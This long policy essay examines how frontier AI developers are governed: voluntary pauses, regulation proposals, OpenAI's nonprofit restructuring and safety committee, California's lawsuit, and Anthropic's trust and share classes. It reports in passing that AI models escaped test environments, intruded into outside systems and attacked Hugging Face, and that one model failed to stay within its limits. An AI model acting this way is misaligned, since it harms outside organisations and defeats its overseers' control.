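| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training, for several weeks | Its models' three intrusions |
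| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, until 1 October | The escape of 20 September |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI said in August that it was slowing development and release because of security and alignment concerns (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*). The two-week figure comes from Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic described its own August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set for it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

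Three of the six followed an intrusion or an escape, so the companies acted after outsiders had borne the risk. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for private control, because the company found the problem in an internal test and gave up a planned product before the public could use it. Together the six show that companies can exercise restraint despite competition, even when they have investors to satisfy.

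They show much less about what would happen if restraint were really expensive. Most of the pauses lasted weeks, and in every case the company decided when the danger had passed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had since repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs.

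The November delay is the most interesting case because Anthropic says nothing forced it. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and Amodei put off the next round by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial". According to UA.News, the company also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic will recover part of the lost time.

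Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can confirm the new one. Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so the delay didn't affect what it was selling that season. But Tech Trenches concedes that some delay probably happened, since Anthropic had already disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The share price rose on the day of Amodei's announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay.

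### The companies ask for rules

Amodei first called for the industry to slow down on 12 September, and Sam Altman agreed within hours. Later that month the main laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for independent audits, outside evaluators in each laboratory, and government power to block training or releases. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and would have each company prove its safeguards before it passes the next threshold. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, notes that the United States had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

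Companies rarely make calls like these, but it is still disputed whose interests the rules would serve. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that audits and evaluators cost about the same for a large company as for a small one, so large companies can afford them and small competitors can't. Amodei replies that the rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves the exact line to a regulator, so small developers can't yet know whether the rules would cover them.

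There is some evidence of private lobbying. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and that one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise it. The revision concerned whether federal rules would override stricter state laws. By November Amodei was arguing publicly that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. He argues that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, and lose influence when the public starts paying attention, as it has with AI.

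Slowing down could also be profitable. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, points out that each new model costs far more than the last, so a shared pause would make it easier for investors to see when the laboratories will earn a profit. A company can both believe AI is dangerous and benefit from a pause. That is a reason to judge each proposal by its effects on safety and competitors, and to have someone other than the companies write the final text.

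### Could better rules be enough?

People who favour private ownership can accept most of this record and still oppose changing who owns frontier AI. They can argue that liability, audits and regulation would correct the failures while preserving the capital and competition that private ownership brings.

A statute that bound every American developer would be a good answer to racing between private companies. A company that slows down alone can lose ground to its rivals, and a joint slowdown may be illegal. In September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down together. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News. With a statute, no company would lose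 ground to a domestic rival by obeying it, and the companies wouldn't need a private agreement that a court might treat as a cartel.

Liability is less promising, although the law probably covers cases like the July attack. Courts award damages for the harm that occurred, and the harm to Hugging Face was small compared with what the attack revealed about the agents. A company therefore pays little in damages for a near miss, even one that should completely change its behaviour.

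Audits can find near misses, as METR and Redwood's review did. But OpenAI could have refused that review, and a yearly audit like the one Ball proposes could easily have missed an attack that lasted five days. Evaluators who work inside the laboratory all year would have a better chance of catching such an attack, if the law guaranteed their access and let them report what they found.

Michael said of the Hugging Face attack, "I don't know what kind of regulation would stop that from happening." One possibility is a rule requiring companies to tell a regulator when a model leaves its test environment, and to stop running the model until the regulator agrees to a restart. Leaving a test environment is much easier to define than "danger", so a court could usually tell whether it had happened. If OpenAI's report is accurate, the rule would have applied in late May, about six weeks before the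 attack. It would have to cover models that the public can't use, because OpenAI mainly blames an internal research model. Constantin notes that Europe's current rules may not cover that model.

California's experience with regulating frontier developers has been discouraging so far. Since January 2026, state law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework it published in May, OpenAI said it would rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no such ratings for the models OpenAI has released since (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and it did assess the models under a different framework of its own. The largest fine is $1 million per violation,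 which would have little effect on when a company releases a major model.

These are faults of one weak law, and a legislature could write a stronger one without owning the companies. However, neither a national law nor nationalizing the American companies would bind foreign competitors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

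## What happened to the nonprofit that was meant to control OpenAI?

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT. But it no longer runs that company, and its right to block the company's decisions mostly covers safety and security. OpenAI's leaders had planned to leave it with even less control, until two state attorneys general pressed them to change the plan.

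### From donations to capped profits

Sam Altman testified in May 2026 that he and his co-founders set up OpenAI partly because they didn't want one person to be in charge of AGI. Google seemed so far ahead at the time that he almost didn't try (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). A nonprofit suited the founders' purpose because nobody could buy control of it. Its directors owed their duties to its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity".

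Nobody could invest in the nonprofit, and donations came nowhere near the cost of the computing power that OpenAI wanted. The founders were already discussing a for-profit company before Musk left the board in 2018. Altman testified that Musk wanted "total control" of the company at first and promised to reduce that control over time. According to Altman, when the others asked what would happen to the company if Musk died, Musk said he might pass it on to his children. Altman was testifying as a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, so this is one side's account.

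In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary with capped profits. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, which was 100 times for the first group, and everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept what Not For Private Gain calls "management-level" control. The board could fire the chief executive and decide what the company built and sold. Microsoft, the largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology except for AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided never to sell AGI.

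On paper this was very strong protection, because investors had limited rights to income and no control, and the people in charge had no shareholders to please.

### The board fires its chief executive

The board used its main power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Investors had no vote. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and within five days Altman was chief executive again. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

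The board gave no safety reason for the dismissal, so we can't tell from this episode whether the nonprofit could have stopped a dangerous model. But the threat of a walkout was enough to defeat the board, without anyone amending a contract or winning a court case.

Testimony in 2026 pointed to another weakness: part-time directors learn most of what they know from the executives they supervise. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time, said Altman once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She did not believe him. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who helped remove Altman, said he had spent months gathering evidence beforehand. Gold and Delouya report that when Altman was asked about directors' accusations of dishonesty, he mostly said he wasn't aware of them or asked to see the specific testimony.

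### The plan to end nonprofit control

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to change its structure. It argued that large companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, that it needed more capital than it had expected, and that investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares without unusual restrictions. Under the plan, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

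Investors were pressuring OpenAI. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed in March 2025 to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, but it could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

However, the need for capital is an argument for changing investors' income rights, and OpenAI also proposed to change who controls the company. Investors who reasonably refuse to put tens of billions of dollars into shares with a capped return might still buy uncapped shares in a company whose directors a nonprofit appoints. Some investors were also willing to invest under the old structure. They valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and were discussing $340 billion by January, although some of that price probably reflected a hope that the caps would be removed.

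California had dealt with a similar plan before. In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint and sold part of it to the public. Blue Cross at first maintained that this did not oblige it to give assets to charity. Regulators and consumer groups disagreed, and when the conversion ended in 1996, roughly $3 billion went to two new health foundations.

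Some critics wanted much the same for OpenAI. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* argued that the attorney general could make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to other nonprofits. That would have protected the money but not necessarily the mission. A foundation can improve people's health without running an insurer, but OpenAI's nonprofit exists to influence how AGI gets built. Without power over the developer, it would have to argue its case from outside, however much money it had.

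### The reversal of May 2025

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 after hearing that OpenAI planned to convert. She hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, ran a parallel investigation. A coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups campaigned against the plan. The Economic Security Project describes the coalition as one of the driving forces behind California's inquiry.

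On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. This is plausible, because both could have gone to court over the charity's assets, and a long case would have endangered the money from SoftBank.

OpenAI may also have had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in place. That February, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk. Not For Private Gain cites the article and warns that such rights can simply entrench the sitting directors. Voting rights that block a hostile buyer protect those directors whether or not they care about the mission.

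OpenAI removed the profit caps anyway, so investors got the ordinary shares that OpenAI said they needed. The nonprofit still kept part of its control, which suggests that OpenAI never had to end nonprofit control to raise the money. This evidence is limited, because the nonprofit kept much narrower control than it had before.

### What changed on 28 October 2025

The recapitalization turned OpenAI's capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation received 26 percent of the ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a special voting share called Class N. (Anthropic also has a Class N, but it carries no votes.) This table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three structures.

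| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the business | Nonprofit's board | Company's board | Company's board |
| Chooses the company's directors | Nonprofit | Shareholders | Nonprofit, though shareholders can remove some |
| Has the last word on safety | Nonprofit's board | Company's board | Nonprofit's safety committee |
| Governs AGI | Nonprofit | Company, by default | Company, subject to the safety committee |
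| Receives profits above the old caps | Nonprofit | Shareholders | Shareholders, including the nonprofit |

Bonta agreed not to object in return for commitments that OpenAI accepted in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware secured very similar commitments.

#### Appointing and removing directors

Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, as long as it holds the Class N stock. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. These powers don't depend on the Foundation's 26 percent stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation would control the board even if it sold that stake.

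The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors. When the deal took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, was also a director of the company. As Foundation directors, these people must decide whether to remove themselves from the company's board. To address this, the memorandum requires a yearly training session on their duties and gives the Foundation one year to find a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

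Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors would use this power against directors who took the mission too seriously. For now, the Foundation could make a removal difficult by voting its 26 percent against it. The other side would then need 66.7 percent of all shares out of the remaining 74, or about nine in ten. If the Foundation's stake fell to 10 percent, about three in four would be enough. The Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors if it sold its shares, but those directors would be easier to remove.

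#### Decisions on safety and security

On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, they follow the usual rule for public benefit corporations and balance the two.

This is the most valuable clause in the memorandum, but its scope is unclear. Releasing a model is obviously a safety decision. A contract with the Pentagon, a lobbying campaign against a safety law or a cut to the safety research budget might not be, and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions count. The clause also can't stop directors from deciding that the mission supports the commercially attractive choice. They could sincerely believe that a six-month delay would let a less careful rival take the lead and so be bad for humanity.

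#### The safety committee

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation, not the company. Its chair cannot be a company director, but he can attend all the company's board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. The committee can require the company to take steps to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A separate contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

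OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The memorandum mentions halting a release, but the worst incident so far, the attack on Hugging Face, happened during internal testing. The committee also oversees model development, so it can probably intervene in testing too, but outsiders can't be sure without seeing the contract.

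#### Notice to the attorney general

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. Senior company managers must be available to meet his office every quarter.

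The memorandum gives him time to react, but no veto. If he disliked a change, he would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court. The notice clause covers only corporate changes, so OpenAI doesn't have to warn him before it releases a risky model.

### The nonprofit's money before and after

The old caps were supposed to ensure that most of the gain would go to the public if AGI made OpenAI enormously profitable. Whether the Foundation's 26 percent stake is a fair exchange for those caps depends on how large the company becomes.

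Suppose the investors' caps add up to C, and the total value to be shared out is V. Under the old design, the nonprofit gets V − C when V is larger than C, and nothing when it isn't. Under the new one it gets 0.26V. The two are equal when

V − C = 0.26V, so V = C/0.74, or about 1.35C

The next table assumes, purely for illustration, that the caps came to $1 trillion.

| Total value (V) | Nonprofit's share, old design | Nonprofit's share, 26% stake |
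|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation does better under the new design if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but far worse if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders hoped, which is the outcome the caps were designed for. OpenAI has never disclosed the actual caps, so nobody outside the company knows the break-even point. The calculation also leaves out the small ordinary stake the nonprofit held before, reportedly about 2 percent, and any later dilution.

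The illustration also leaves out the warrant, which gives the Foundation extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A 26 percent stake worth $130 billion implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion, so the warrant would pay out at a valuation of about $5 trillion if OpenAI issues no new shares. Under the illustration's assumptions, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's stake from 26 to 80 percent to match the old design at that valuation. OpenAI describes the extra shares as significant but hasn't said how many there are.

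Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant rewards the Foundation for preferring speed to caution, and could bias its safety committee. The worry is reasonable, but the old design partly shared this fault, since it gave the nonprofit almost nothing unless the company grew past the caps. The warrant adds a deadline, so the Foundation could lose all of the extra shares if there were a delay of several years, whereas under the old design a delay would only have postponed the money.

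The Foundation can at least spend some of its wealth now. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, and it had said it would spend at least $1 billion, about half a percent of that, within a year. American law makes private foundations pay out around 5 percent of their assets each year, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation and has no minimum, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* explains. In that article Orson Aguilar, a leader of the civic coalition, asked whether it was a real foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". OpenAI has also proposed a 5 percent stake for the federal government, but hasn't said whether the Foundation would supply any of the shares.

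### Has the safety committee ever blocked anything?

There is no public record that it has. The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes in its second review of the restructuring. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models, that its requests for more information had held up a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

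This is more than Kolter was willing to say in a 2025 interview, and he said it under oath. His testimony is good evidence that the committee reads what the company sends it and that its questions can slow a release. But the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. And because the company never resisted, we don't know what would happen if the committee ordered a halt that would cost billions of dollars. OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would be better evidence if the committee had forced it, but nothing public shows that it did.

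It is also unclear how much the committee is told. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The company hasn't said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes at the time, when a halt might have prevented the attack.

The committee consists of part-time directors, and as of September 2026 there was no public sign that it had staff of its own. The Foundation had hired people to give away money but had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". His description is hard to reconcile with a memorandum that gives a committee of the nonprofit final authority on safety.

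The Foundation could fix the staffing problem without anyone's permission. Under the memorandum, the company must supply whatever people and services the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, its board decides. The board could, for example, demand twenty engineers to check the company's safety tests.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, was also out of date. It dated from April 2025 and didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. It also listed no safeguards for models at the "critical" level of danger. OpenAI had left those for a later update, but it rated GPT-6 Astra critical for hacking before the update was ready. To its credit, the company had announced in August that it would revise the framework and slow some training in the meantime.

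### The first year's marks

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board but not the company's. This met the requirement for a second director who doesn't also serve the company, several weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October, calls the appointment the "bare minimum" and suggests that the uproar over the company's safety record explains the timing.

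They have a point about the numbers, because nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards. But the choice of Christiano matters too. Not For Private Gain had asked in November 2025 for a new director with expertise in what the nonprofit now oversees, and he clearly has it. He is better placed than most directors to notice when an explanation from the company's engineers doesn't make sense, but he can't outvote the others.

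The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, are on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Other directors have closer financial ties. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras. Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides which of them qualify.

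The report card concludes overall that OpenAI's governance met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Its complaint that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission is weaker. OpenAI did remove the word from a published mission statement, but the memorandum protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, rates the company as complying with that clause. The group is more doubtful about compliance with three other clauses: the rule that safety decisions consider only the mission, the independence of directors, and the resources the company gives the nonprofit.

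### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had breached a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit project into a profit-making one. Microsoft was a co-defendant. Musk asked the court to make OpenAI a nonprofit again, remove Altman and Brockman from the board and return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, had sued only after failing to get control of it, and was trying to hurt a competitor to his own AI business.

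Musk lost his case in May 2026 because he had brought it too late, so no court has decided whether the restructuring betrayed the charity's purpose. OpenAI can't fairly treat the result as approval of what it did. Musk has appealed.

The trial still gave the public information it wouldn't otherwise have: Kolter's account of the two delays, Taylor's description of the nonprofit's role and the figures for Altman's investments. OpenAI had volunteered very little of this.

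### California goes to court

In October 2025 California Attorney General Bonta said the concessions he had won would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). On 16 November 2026 he filed a lawsuit whose defendants include both the company and the Foundation.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. According to the complaint, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs that they had got out. It had assured the public that it monitored such tests closely. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by sending little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, the regular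 meetings promised in the memorandum didn't give him the information he needed.

The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that every major laboratory has the same problem. He also pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published. Publishing those reports went beyond what many companies would do after such an incident. But the reply doesn't address the charge that OpenAI misled people about its precautions, which could be true even if every rival had the same problem.

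Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he objects to. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that he is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The court order is probably a more serious threat to OpenAI than the penalties, which would total about $200,000, a small sum for the company, if the court counted each of the 80 or so known incidents as one violation. The penalties could be much larger if it counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement.

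The lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to businesses of every kind, so Bonta could have brought much the same case against a developer with no nonprofit above it. The structure he negotiated has so far given him a second defendant, but it has not clearly prevented anything.

### Why the nonprofit lost ground

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and argues that all three choose money over mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal structure. OpenAI's history fits this argument well. It changed its structure in 2019 and again in 2025 to attract more capital, and investors' rights grew each time.

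The nonprofit may also have lost control for reasons other than the need for capital. In November 2023 the employees defeated the board, helped by Microsoft's offer to hire them. A nonprofit with a huge endowment might have lost that fight too, if its staff had trusted the chief executive more than the directors. The make-up of the board may also matter, because directors who serve both organisations have little reason to let one obstruct the other. Separating the boards would cost almost nothing compared with replacing the investors' money. All these pressures acted on OpenAI at once, so we can't tell from its history which of them a better-designed nonprofit would most need to resist.

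It also can't show whether the nonprofit made OpenAI safer. Anthropic never had a nonprofit parent, and its models broke into other organisations' systems too. Without the nonprofit, OpenAI might have released the two delayed models on schedule and caused some harm, or the delays may have made no difference.

In December 2024 OpenAI's leadership proposed giving up the nonprofit's control, although the nonprofit's board had full authority to refuse. Two elected state officials preserved part of that control. They had leverage because OpenAI couldn't finish a deal worth billions of dollars without knowing they wouldn't object. Once the deal was done, Bonta, one of the two officials, had much less leverage, and within about a year he was complaining to a court that OpenAI wouldn't answer his questions. Nonprofit control of a developer therefore depends on how reliable the nonprofit's directors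 are, unless someone outside has both the authority to step in and a way to find out what is going on.

OpenAI's next big transaction will be selling shares to the public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's right to appoint directors and the safety committee's contract will both remain in force after the listing. If the terms of the sale would reduce the rights of the Class N stock, the Foundation must first approve them, and Bonta must get 21 days' notice.

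## Can other company structures hold a developer to a public purpose?

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2020, has an ordinary board of directors and no controlling charity. An independent trust chooses most of the directors. The trust has much less direct power than OpenAI's nonprofit had in 2023. Two weeks after that nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, an Anthropic spokesperson said the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

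### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust dates from 2023 and has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors. In October 2026 one seat was empty, and the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

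The trust's single Class T share lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust gained this power in stages, starting with one of five seats (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). It also receives advance notice of some major board decisions. According to the prospectus, it has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

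Having a majority of the board seats doesn't always give the trust a majority of the votes. loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four seats was vacant on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and an investors' representative. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei could have won a vote that split the board along those lines. The trust could have prevented this by filling its seat.

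Two of the trust's directors sit on the board's safety and risk committee. However, because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent committees. The Standard (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee for board nominations.

### The founders' share and the other classes

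Five classes of shares divide the income and the votes:

| Class | Main holders | Income | Votes | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | One per share, up to 49.9% in total | Gains power when Class F ends |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one | Generally becomes Class A when an unrelated buyer acquires it |
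| F | The seven founders' joint company | No | 50.1% on general matters | Ends when too few founders remain |
| T | The trust | No | Elects and removes most directors | No expiry date |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only | Begins with the flotation |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven founders can decide any general shareholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders can't reach a majority, for example because one has left and the other six are divided three against three, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The public would then have real influence that it otherwise lacks.

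Lichtenberg reports that each founder could give away 98 percent of their Anthropic shares and still have a say. If all seven did that, they would control a majority of the general votes while owning about 0.2 percent of the company.

A founder who quits, dies, sells too many shares or is dismissed for cause can lose their place in the joint company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The Class F share disappears once the number of remaining founders, including successors by the newspaper's account, has been below three for 90 days. The board then splits into three groups that serve three-year terms, with one group elected at a time. These staggered elections slow a hostile takeover because a buyer can't replace the whole board at once.

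If the founders were gone, Class A shareholders would choose the three directors that the trust doesn't choose. The trust would be the most powerful single voter in the company, but its trustees would still have to act through directors, so Mowshowitz slightly overstates its power when he expects it to run Anthropic from then on. If others also gained control of the trust's share, people with no commitment to the public benefit could choose most of the directors, though the directors would still have a legal duty to it.

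### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic's charter before the flotation had no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary share required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. But loops infers that the trust agreement, a separate document that was not public in early October, lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

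Critics had worried about this for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms Anthropic hadn't published. In June 2026, Fortune described a paper that prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but notes that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement.

Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus differently, concluding that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The new Class E shares fit this reading, since they give employees a vote only on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". He doesn't say in his summary what majority of employees would have to agree. If nine in ten had to, the trust would be very hard to remove, while a simple majority would leave it dependent on the founders' popularity.

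If he is right, neither outside investors nor the founders can abolish the trust on their own. That is better protection against investors than the arrangement Fortune described, but weaker protection against management, because the employees work for the people the trust is supposed to oversee. Many also own ordinary shares, which could lose value after a costly safety decision. At OpenAI, more than nine in ten employees sided with the chief executive against the board. If Anthropic's staff sided with the founders in the same way, the founders would have the votes to overrule the trust.

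### What would happen if Anthropic delayed a release?

Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model in 2027 and its tests suggest the model could help attackers shut down power grids. Dario Amodei wants to delay the release for six months, which would cost $20 billion in sales. Most public shareholders want the model released immediately.

Amodei can order the delay as chief executive, and the board can overrule him if four of its seven directors disagree. The trust can't directly order a delay or overrule him, but it could replace some or all of its four directors with people who shared its view of the release.

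The public shareholders could do very little. They can't remove the trust's directors, and the founders can outvote them on the other three seats. Even if they passed a resolution demanding the release, it would normally be only advisory, because Delaware law gives the board the power to manage the company. Amazon and Google, which hold mainly Class N shares, couldn't vote. They could put pressure on Anthropic through the computing power they supply, or by refusing to invest more. Google agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $40 billion more, but $30 billion of that depended on milestones (Nolan, 2026).

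By law, a shareholder needs $2 million of stock to bring a public benefit lawsuit. That is about 24,100 shares at the offering price, so many investment funds could sue. But they would have trouble winning, because Anthropic's directors could point to their duty to people whom the model might harm, and the prospectus warned investors that the company might delay or abandon opportunities to serve its public purpose, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

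The structure therefore protects a chief executive who wants to be careful very well. If instead Amodei wanted to release the model and the trust's directors didn't, all four could vote to halt the release, and to dismiss him if he refused. If they hesitated, the trustees could replace them, but only if the trustees learned about the danger well before the release.

The founders might then ask employees to help them overrule the trust. They could also threaten to leave, which no voting rule can prevent. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap in 2023 that she could imagine a crisis like OpenAI's happening there. The trust has more formal power now than it did then, when it could appoint only one director. Nobody knows whether the directors it appoints would hold firm if most of the staff were about to resign.

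### What does public benefit status require?

Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted that purpose, but doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the report.

Delaware law lets directors put safety before profit but rarely requires it, because their duty to balance the purpose against other interests is easy to satisfy. Under the statute, directors meet that duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of sound judgment would approve. The six-month delay would pass this test. An immediate release might pass too, if the directors concluded in good faith that careful companies have to stay ahead of reckless ones.

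The statute also says that directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because the company's conduct affects them. If an attack using the model cut off a hospital's electricity, the hospital could try to sue Anthropic for damages under ordinary law, but it couldn't sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. A fund that cared about safety could buy $2 million of shares and sue the directors on that ground, perhaps before the release, but it would probably lose because the test is so lenient.

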